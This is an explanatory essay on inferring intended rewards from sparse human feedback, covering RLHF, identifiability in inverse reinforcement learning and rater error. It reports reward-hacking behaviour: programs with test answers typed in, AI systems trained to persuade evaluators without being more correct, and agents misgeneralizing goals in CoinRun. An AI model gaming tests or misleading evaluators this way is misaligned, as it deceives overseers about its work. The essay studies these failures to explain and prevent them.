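# What AI systems should infer from sparse feedback that rarely disambiguates intent

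## What does it mean for feedback to fit many accounts of what people want?

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgments because, for most useful tasks, nobody can write down exactly what counts as success. A person demonstrates the task, picks the better of two attempts, or corrects a mistake, and a training procedure turns those signals into behaviour. A finite set of signals almost always fits more than one account of what the person wants. Suppose someone compares pairs of computer programs and nearly always prefers the one that works. In almost every pair, that program is also the one that passes the tests supplied with the task. "They want programs that work" and "they want programs that pass the tests" then predict the same choices, and a system trained on those choices could have learned either. Only an unusual case separates the two accounts, such as a program with the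 tests' expected answers typed into it, which passes every test but is useless for anything else.

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *reward function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better ones. A *policy* is the system's rule for acting, which gives a probability for each available action in a given situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the reply, so the policy is the language model. Training adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

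The *intended reward* is the function that scores outcomes as the person would want them scored, and the system cannot observe it. The system instead uses a *proxy reward*, a stated or learned score that may differ from the intended one. A *hypothesis about intent* is any function that the system considers a possible intended reward. Most of the theory assumes that an intended reward exists, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that there might be no true reward function for matters of taste, where people's judgments can be inconsistent.

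### Kinds of feedback

In a *demonstration*, the person performs the task, such as by driving the car or writing the answer the chatbot should have given. In a *comparison*, they see two attempts and choose one. A *rating* is a score for a single attempt, such as four out of five or a thumbs up. A *correction* changes something the system is already doing, such as when someone pushes a robot's arm away from a glass. A *written reward* is an explicit scoring rule, such as one point per parcel delivered and minus ten per breakage.

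*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats different kinds of feedback as choices a person makes from a set of options. Someone with intended reward *r* picks option *c* with probability proportional to exp(β·*r*(*c*)), where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best one. The set of options depends on the kind of feedback. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has every course of action the person could have taken. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. But except in comparisons, the system usually has to guess the options, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

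Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. The candidate rewards put different weights on staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. A person compares two paths, one over the rug and one around it, and picks the one around. The system can then rule out half of the candidates, those under which walking over the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates the path around the rug, the system can also rule out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have taken a path that never reaches it.

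Some feedback can't settle a question however carefully the person gives it, and which questions it leaves open depends on the kind of feedback. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how many candidate rewards remain consistent with each kind. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest candidates, since a demonstration ranks one behaviour above many alternatives and a comparison ranks it above only one. With unlimited feedback, the order reversed and comparisons left the fewest. The advantage of demonstrations also depends on the person being good at the task, and often they aren't. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people frequently don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

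### From comparisons to a reward model

Language-model developers mostly collect comparisons, because judging is easier than writing. Most people can say which of two poems they like better without being able to write either. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone currently trains on pairwise choices and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It says that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

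$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with two options and β set to 1. If the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If they differ by 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the option with the higher reward, and a gap of about 2.2 raises that to 90%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' Elo points to predict who wins.

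A *reward model* is a neural network that scores pieces of behaviour. It is trained so that its scores, put through this formula, match people's recorded choices as closely as possible. Its scores then serve as the proxy reward for training another model. Researchers call the whole procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the first modern version, for video games and simulated robots. The policy acted and learned from the current reward model while people chose between pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the system updated the reward model to fit their choices. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good scoring rule. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, so it relied on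 the reward model's extrapolation for the rest.

OpenAI applied the method to chatbots with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and used it to train the chatbot further. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this evidence, which is that the contractors had not written most of the prompts. They had to guess what a customer had meant, so each label reflected one reader's guess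 about intent.

RLHF is no longer all of this stage of training. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where an answer key or test suite serves as a written reward. Human choices still matter. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company pays crowd workers for "preference selection" and also trains the model towards values in a written constitution.

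Each comparison carries so little information, Kaufmann and colleagues warn, that reward models trained on comparisons are prone to attribute people's choices to the wrong feature of the behaviour they chose.

### How much a label should change the odds

Bayes' rule makes "fits equally well" precise. The system starts with a probability for each hypothesis about intent, the *prior*. When a label arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that hypothesis gave to the label, then rescales so that everything sums to one. The result is the *posterior*. With two hypotheses it is simpler to work with odds:

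$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid \text{label})}{P(H_2 \mid \text{label})} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(\text{label} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{label} \mid H_2)}$$

Only the last ratio depends on the label. If both hypotheses gave the label the same chance, the ratio is 1 and nothing moves.

In the programs example, H₁ is that the person wants programs that work, H₂ is that they want programs that pass the tests, and the system starts at 50/50. The rater has a 90% chance of picking the option that their intended reward scores higher. The system then receives a thousand labels, all on pairs where one program works and passes while the other does neither. On each pair, both hypotheses give 90% to the same choice, so each label multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or by 0.1/0.1 when the rater slips, and the odds are still even after all thousand labels.

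The rater next sees a *disambiguating case*, a situation in which the remaining hypotheses predict different feedback. One program has the test answers typed in, while the other works but fails a test that contains a typo. The rater picks the one that works. That choice had a probability of 90% under H₁ and 10% under H₂, so the odds move from even to 9 to 1 in favor of H₁, a probability of 90%. A second independent label favoring the working program would raise the odds to 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. If the second label favored the other program instead, the odds would return to even.

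Ordinary feedback like the thousand labels is strong evidence against hypotheses that predict it badly, but it doesn't help choose between two that predict it equally well. Suppose one hypothesis is that the person only wants short programs, and length has nothing to do with which program works. This hypothesis then treats each choice as a coin flip. After ten ordinary labels, nine of them going to the working program, it is already about 40 to 1 behind.

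Practical systems seldom do this full calculation. Jeon and colleagues note that it is often intractable, and that much of the work on reward learning computes only the single reward function that fits best. A network trained on the thousand labels would therefore return one set of scores, with no sign that a rival would have fitted just as well. Testing its accuracy on fresh labels of the ordinary kind would not expose the tie either. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels had played no part in training 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors they had trained on. That is a good check on whether a reward model has merely memorised particular people's habits, but two hypotheses that agree on ordinary prompts would both pass it. Brown (2025), in *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI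 Systems*, concludes that a system should keep track of its uncertainty about what the person intends.

### Noise, unidentifiability and rarity

People use "ambiguous feedback" for at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Sometimes the problem is the raters, who get tired, misread the instructions, or want different things from one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, meaning unwanted variation that hides the true label, from disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and deserves study in its own right. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no preference, because the annotator had none and answered anyway. When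 they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also describe a case that consistency checks would miss, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each applies their own reading consistently.

Asking more people reduces random error. If five raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 99% of the time. But on an ordinary pair of programs, even a near-perfect label leaves the odds between H₁ and H₂ unchanged. Noise does the most harm in the disambiguating cases, where the system may have only one label. One time in ten, that label would leave the system 90% confident in the wrong hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a related problem by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, however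 obvious the choice. On that assumption, even the clearest comparison is labeled wrongly 5% of the time, and no single label can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19.

In other situations, even flawless raters would not help, because no data of the kind the system receives could separate the hypotheses. An intended reward is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would recover it. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two ways that inferring a reward function from watching someone act can fail. First, behavior cannot distinguish a reward function from one with every reward doubled, or with the same constant added to all of them. This is harmless, because these changes affect no decision in any environment. Second, behavior in one environment can fit rewards that would lead to different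 decisions in another. A psychologist who watches a mouse run to a corner holding both cheese and water will never learn which it was after, however many runs they record. A maze with the cheese and the water in different corners would settle it. Larian and colleagues make the same point about feedback in general: even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave real uncertainty about the reward, and the remedy is to vary the environment.

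The remaining problem is rarity, which is the subject of most of what follows. Here disambiguating cases do occur in ordinary use, and a reliable rater would label them correctly, but there are very few of them. The *share of disambiguating cases*, α, is the fraction of ordinary cases in which the remaining hypotheses predict different feedback. When α is small but above zero, collecting enough ordinary feedback eventually distinguishes the hypotheses (the amount needed can be calculated), and searching for disambiguating cases does so sooner. When α = 0, no amount of ordinary feedback is enough, and a different kind of data is needed. Unidentifiable intent is in that sense the limiting case of rare evidence. The psychologist with one maze has α = 0. If one maze in ten thousand had the cheese and the water in different corners, α would be 0.0001, and after a few hundred runs the notebook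 would almost certainly look the same as it does with one maze.

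## How much could feedback reveal even if there were no limit to it?

Research on this question began with demonstrations. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) starts with the easiest case, in which the system knows what the person would do in every situation and the person always acts optimally. Even then, many rewards explain the behaviour equally well. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the trivial example of a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal, including the person's. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) adds a reward that is positive for whichever action the person took and zero for any other, which also fits the behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain why the person chose those actions.

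Ng and Russell suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a tie-breaking rule, like a preference for simple rewards, and nothing in the observed behaviour justifies it.

### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Doubling every reward changes no decision, and neither does *rescaling* by any other positive number *c*:

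$$R'(s,a,s') = c \cdot R(s,a,s')$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the situation that follows.

*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It gives each situation an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), its potential, and changes the reward like this:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number just below 1 that makes a reward count for a little less with each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, the kitchen has a potential of 10 and every other room has 0. A robot now gains 9 points for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, the discounted loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. If it stays, it loses 1 point per step, and the discounted total of those losses, continued forever, is also 9. Someone reading the numbers might think the person loved kitchens, but no plan has gained or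 lost ground against any other. Over a whole future the potentials cancel in the same way, apart from the one at the start:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R'_t = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping shifts the return of every plan that begins in *s*₀ by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this shaping and positive rescaling preserve the best policy, and that any other change to the reward can alter which policy is best without further assumptions about the environment.

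People don't always choose the best action, and their lapses carry information. If someone takes one route nine times out of ten and another route the tenth time, the ratio suggests how much better they think the first one is. Cao and colleagues worked out what stays unknown when the system has these frequencies exactly. In their model the person likes good outcomes but also varies their actions to a degree set by λ. The rewards that fit are then

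$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where π(*a*|*s*) is how often the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *T*(*s*′|*s*,*a*) is the chance that the action leads to *s*′. The function *v*(*s*) is how good it is to be in *s*, counting everything that follows. Any *v* whatsoever gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. The last two terms are shaping again, with −*v* as the potential, averaged over the places the action might lead.

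Even unlimited observation of a person's choices leaves one number per situation undetermined. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves in each has 400 unknown rewards. The frequencies of the four moves in each cell must sum to one, so they determine only three numbers per cell, or 300 in total, leaving 100 undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this as a fact about the model, which means that a better estimator would not recover the missing numbers.

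### What each kind of feedback cannot detect

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) extends this analysis beyond demonstrations. It treats each kind of feedback as a function *f* from the true reward to all the data a system could ever gather from that feedback. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of that feedback can distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. In the terms used earlier, the share of cases that disambiguate the two is α = 0. The paper then compares kinds of feedback by which changes to the reward would leave their data the same.

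One such change is new: the table's *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping its average the same. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time and sets off an alarm the other half. Demonstrations reveal only the average reward for pressing the button, so they can't distinguish +1 for the door and −1 for the alarm from the reverse.

| Unlimited feedback of this kind | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
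|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Rescaling, shaping, redistribution, and anything else that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by someone whose lapses follow a known formula | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole attempts | Shaping that gives every starting situation the same potential |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | None of the above |
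| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

None of these kinds can reveal the reward for an event that cannot happen.

Counterintuitively, noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that helps explain why. A safe action scores 0 points, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. If the prize is worth 11 points, the gamble gains half a point on average and the person should take it. If the prize is worth 9, the gamble loses half a point on average. In both cases, someone who never errs ranks the prize above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so their comparisons never show whether to gamble.

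A person's mistakes would reveal how strongly they prefer the prize to nothing, at least under the Bradley-Terry formula. They would mistakenly choose no prize about once in 60,000 tries if the prize were worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were worth 9. A system would need tens of thousands of repetitions of the same comparison to notice the difference. It would also need people's mistakes to follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise don't reveal how strong a preference is.

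### When the leftover ambiguity does harm

Not knowing the reward matters only if it changes what the system does. Let *g* be whatever the system computes from the reward, such as the best policy for a particular building. The ambiguity left by feedback *f* is harmless for that purpose if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. Most kinds of feedback pass this test when the system acts optimally in the environment it learned in. All the remaining rewards then recommend the same behaviour, so it makes no difference which of them the system holds. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because of cases like the gamble.

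Problems arise when the system applies its reward in a new environment. In a building where the button always sets off the alarm, the two rewards for the button lead to opposite choices. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that whenever an action's consequences differ between the old and new environments, redistribution can give that action any average value in the new one without changing the old data.

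Their proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. Rewards attached to the action alone can be wrong in a new environment. In the kitchen example, where the kitchen has a potential of 10, suppose the system recorded the 9 points under "take the left door" because that door led to the kitchen. In a house where the left door leads to the garage, the robot would still get 9 points for going through it. It loses no points for leaving the garage, so it could keep going in and out, collecting points for something the person never wanted.

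### Finish fast or never finish

Amin and Singh counted adding a constant to every reward as a harmless change, which is right if the task never ends or every attempt lasts equally long. But many tasks end as soon as the goal is reached, and in those, adding a constant can make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it.

Knox and colleagues use a small grid in which every step costs 1 point until the robot reaches its destination. Take two clips of two steps each, one heading towards the destination and one heading away. Each totals −2. If every step earned +1 instead, each would total +2. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the totals, which is 0 both times, so it predicts a coin flip both times. In general, adding *c* to every step of two clips of length *L* makes no difference to the comparison:

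$$\left(\textstyle\sum r_1 + cL\right) - \left(\textstyle\sum r_2 + cL\right) = \textstyle\sum r_1 - \textstyle\sum r_2$$

Comparisons between trajectories of equal length therefore can't distinguish a reward of −1 per step from a reward of +1 per step, no matter how many are collected. Yet a robot that loses a point per step does best by finishing as fast as possible, while one that gains a point per step does best by never finishing.

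Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, which is why all the "any length" comparisons in the table detect it. Developers commonly avoid the problem by making every attempt run for the same time. When Knox and colleagues tried the standard method without a correction for the constant on grid tasks that could end early, it performed catastrophically badly with both simulated and real preferences.

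Most people shown those two clips would surely prefer the one heading for the destination. The tie arises because the standard model assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip and ignore where it leaves the robot. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best possible play:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

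*V*\* is the most the robot could expect to earn from its current situation, and *Q*\* is the most it could still expect after committing to the action it took. Stepping away from the destination has positive regret, and stepping towards it has none. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one. In a delivery game, the regret model also predicted human raters' choices better than the standard model did, and it led to policies that suited people better. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good play, which a rater who doesn't know the task well may struggle to do.

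Chatbot developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step. Under the standard model, comparisons of single steps are the same whatever the discount factor, so they also carry no information about how to trade a good reply now against a better conversation later.

### Choosing an answer when many rewards fit

Each piece of feedback rules out some rewards, as the choice between paths did for the robot and the rug. The *feasible set* contains every reward consistent with all the feedback. The feedback doesn't have to come from experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds the set from several imperfect demonstrators by allowing each to fall short of the best by up to a set amount.

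Most methods then pick an arbitrary reward from the set and proceed as if it were the true one, according to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The test that Skalse and colleagues supply can show whether this is safe, but it only returns yes or no. Two rewards that differ trivially fail it just as two opposites do. Lazzati and Metelli measure the damage instead. Write *L*(*r*,*x*) for the loss from giving answer *x* if *r* were the true reward. Their rule picks the answer whose worst loss over the feasible set 𝓡 is smallest:

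$$x^\star \in \arg\min_{x}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; L(r, x)$$

They call the remaining worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that purpose. The same feedback can be informative for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

In one worked example, Alice drives on a three-lane road where she may meet balls, squares and triangles. She values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, but the system isn't given these values. It must use six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39. Across the rewards that fit the feedback, it ranges from −0.62 to 1.02, so the system answers with the midpoint, 0.2, and reports that it could be off by at most 0.82. A system that used an arbitrary fitting reward could have been off by 1.64, with no indication of how large its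 error might be.

The bound is arguably more useful than the estimate. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback are not even enough to tell which way of driving Alice prefers, and an estimate of 0.2 alone would not have shown that.

One objection to using the worst case is that it gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a sensible one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead uses the centre of the feasible set, a kind of average over the candidate rewards. But an average needs weights, and the feedback doesn't supply them. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume no probabilities over the rewards that fit the feedback. So far, their algorithm handles only estimates of how much someone prefers one policy to another, and other uses need other algorithms.

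### Feedback from several environments

If more of the same feedback won't narrow a bound that is too wide, feedback from a different environment might. The mouse always ran to the corner with both the cheese and the water, so finding out which it wanted would take a maze that puts them in separate corners. Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to present any environment needs only a few to remove this kind of ambiguity.

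Two environments are often enough. The effect of the free numbers *v*(*s*) on the reward depends on where actions lead. If the same actions lead elsewhere in a second environment, a single reward has to satisfy both sets of equations, and most choices of *v* no longer work. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant, which is harmless in the never-ending tasks they study. Observing two people with the same reward in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient, because the differences between them help separate what they want now from what they want later.

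"Sufficiently different" has an exact meaning. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for *n* situations and *k* actions, two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

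Each *T* is a table of where one action leads in one environment, and *I* is the identity matrix. The two environments together have 2*n* unknown values of *v*, and the rank is the number of independent equations that constrain them. A rank of 2*n* − 1 leaves only the constant undetermined. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 situations, the rank was always 35, as the theorem requires. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also met the requirement, one with moves that were random 20% of the time and the other 40%.

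Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays unidentifiable, however many environments are observed, whenever the environment contains something that changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a person's choices can't show whether they like rain, because none of their choices brings rain or stops it. This is harmless as long as the system can't affect the weather either. If it could, the missing preference would matter, and the system's records of human behaviour would contain nothing about it.

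An AI system can act well in one new environment without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for this, which checks whether demonstrations in the new environment would rule out any more rewards. If they would not, optimizing any of the remaining rewards produces the best behaviour there. They tried the test on a grid where wind pushes the agent. After experts had acted under four different wind patterns, more experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the optimal policy under new wind patterns.

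Assumptions about the reward can also make full identification possible. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, where productivity changes independently of the firm's decisions, the rank was 552, but identifying the reward fully needed a rank of 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. The recovered reward could still be wrong if those are not the right quantities.

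All these tests assume perfect knowledge of how the experts behave, and they can mislead badly when the record of that behavior is finite. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows this with a world of two situations, one good and one worthless. In the first environment, nothing the expert does affects where they end up. In the second, one action changes the odds slightly. This pair of environments passes the rank test however small the change is. But experts with almost no control behave almost identically whether they want the good situation or want to avoid it, so the exact negative of the true reward fits the first expert perfectly and the second nearly as well. If a system uses that negated reward in a third environment, where anyone in the good situation can choose to stay or leave, it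 tries to leave whenever it lands there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*, which measure how much the undetectable changes in one environment overlap with those in another. If the angles are large enough, a learned reward that explains both experts closely enough will work under any dynamics. A reward learned from one expert is guaranteed to work only under small changes to that expert's environment.

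In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the system choose which environments to use from a fixed collection. It first requests demonstrations in every environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests more wherever they would most reduce its remaining uncertainty about the reward. After *n* rounds, the worst shortfall across the collection shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, regardless of the collection's size. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is near-optimal. It extends to environments outside the collection with an extra error term, which more demonstrations don't shrink because it comes from parts of the reward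 that no environment in the collection reveals.

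## What happens when the disambiguating cases are rare?

Rare evidence is still evidence, so enough ordinary feedback will eventually settle the question, but "enough" can be a very large number. If a share α of cases are disambiguating and people label *n* cases chosen at random, the chance that none of the *n* is disambiguating is

$$(1-\alpha)^n$$

If one case in a thousand disambiguates (α = 0.001), there is a 37% chance that a thousand labels include no disambiguating case. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 labels. For any small α, the number of labels needed to reach 5% is about 3/α, so the psychologist whose mazes separate the cheese from the water one time in ten thousand would need to record about 30,000 runs. If one in ten thousand of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts could separate two hypotheses about what customers wanted, the contractors would have seen about three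 such prompts on average, with a 4% chance of seeing none.

One case is rarely enough, because its label may be wrong. Unusual cases are often hard to judge, so suppose raters pick the right answer in them only 60% of the time. Write their accuracy as ½ + δ, which makes δ = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that the majority of *T* such labels is wrong with probability at most

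$$e^{-2T\delta^2}$$

Setting this to 1% gives *T* = ln(100)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 230 disambiguating cases. If only one case in 1,000 disambiguates (α = 0.001), people would have to label about 230,000 random cases to collect them. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and a more precise calculation gives about 130 cases, or 130,000 labels. Either way, the total grows as 1/(αδ²), so halving the share of disambiguating cases doubles the number of labels, and halving the raters' edge over chance quadruples it. Raters who are right 90% of the time would need only five disambiguating cases for the same reliability, or about 5,000 random labels.

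A cleverer method than majority vote can't save much. Suppose there are two possible worlds, one in which option A is better in the disambiguating cases and one in which B is. With 60% accuracy, each label on such a case moves the odds by a factor of 1.5, towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time. The average movement towards the truth, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

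$$\kappa(\delta) = 2\delta \ln\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

or 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081. A random label is worth only α times that, since most labels don't move the odds at all. A standard result in statistics, the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, then implies that any method for telling the two worlds apart from *n* random labels has an error rate, averaged over the two worlds, of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\delta)}$$

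For an error rate of 1% at α = 0.001, *n* must be at least 40,000 or so.

### Raters who are wrong in the same direction

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states a bound of this form for RLHF, with the expression above multiplied by the average loss from acting on the wrong hypothesis. The paper also proposes a detector that flags the disambiguating cases so that people label only those. Its formula for the work this requires still contains 1/α, but it counts the cases a system has to search. In the example, the system would search about 230,000 cases and people would label about 230. The detector would need to be very precise, though. If it also flagged 1% of ordinary cases, people would have to label about 2,500 cases to get the same 230.

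Gaikwad's derivation contains an error, and working through it reveals a problem that more labels can't fix. In the earlier pairs, program A has the test answers typed in, and program B works but fails a faulty test. In the first world, the person wants programs that pass the tests, so A is better. Raters choose the better program 60% of the time, so A gets 60% of the votes. In the second world, the person wants programs that work, so B is better. But Gaikwad's setup reverses the raters' bias as well as the reward, so raters choose the better program only 40% of the time, and A again gets 60% of the votes.

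The labels therefore follow the same distribution in both worlds, so no method can do better than a coin flip, whatever *n* is. Gaikwad's lower bound remains true, but only because the real situation is worse than the bound. The proposed majority vote fails because it picks A in both worlds. Both results hold if raters have the same accuracy above 50% in each world, as the calculation above assumed.

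A system can't discover from labels alone that raters are systematically wrong about rare cases. If raters judge one reward correctly 60% of the time, the same labels would result if the opposite reward were the true one and raters judged it wrongly 60% of the time. A million more labels would measure the 60% very precisely but wouldn't show which reward is the true one. Agreement between raters doesn't help either, since people with the same blind spot agree with each other. A good record on ordinary cases helps only if there is some reason to think that it carries over to rare ones.

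Choosing between the two programs requires something besides the labels, such as an assumption that raters are right more often than not, or an independent check like running both programs on new inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which this kind of error mattered. Training on people's feedback taught AI systems to persuade evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

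### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

The calculations so far assume a system that weighs every label properly. Trained neural networks don't do that, and they can learn the wrong thing even from plenty of decisive evidence. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. This differs from ordinary incompetence, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

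*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The feedback was correct, since the reward had always been for reaching the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so α = 0 in this example.

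Langosco and colleagues then retrained the agent with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing it in more levels helped further. In a maze game, they trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

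Agents also seem to choose in fairly consistent ways when training leaves the goal ambiguous. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to fetch one object, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes they had never seen. Training did not determine which object an agent should choose, but object scores based on some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and goals from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

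Not all agents share that preference for shape. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who had read only one of these papers would probably have guessed wrong about the other agent.

### Why a high average score permits the wrong goal

Between α = 0 and the 2% that largely fixed CoinRun, there is a range in which the evidence exists but may not be enough to change what training produces. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why. They call each particular setup of an environment, such as one maze with its walls and cheese, a *level*. Let *V*ᴿ(π; θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns on level θ under the intended reward *R*, and let *R̃* be a proxy reward. A level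 is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended reward:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

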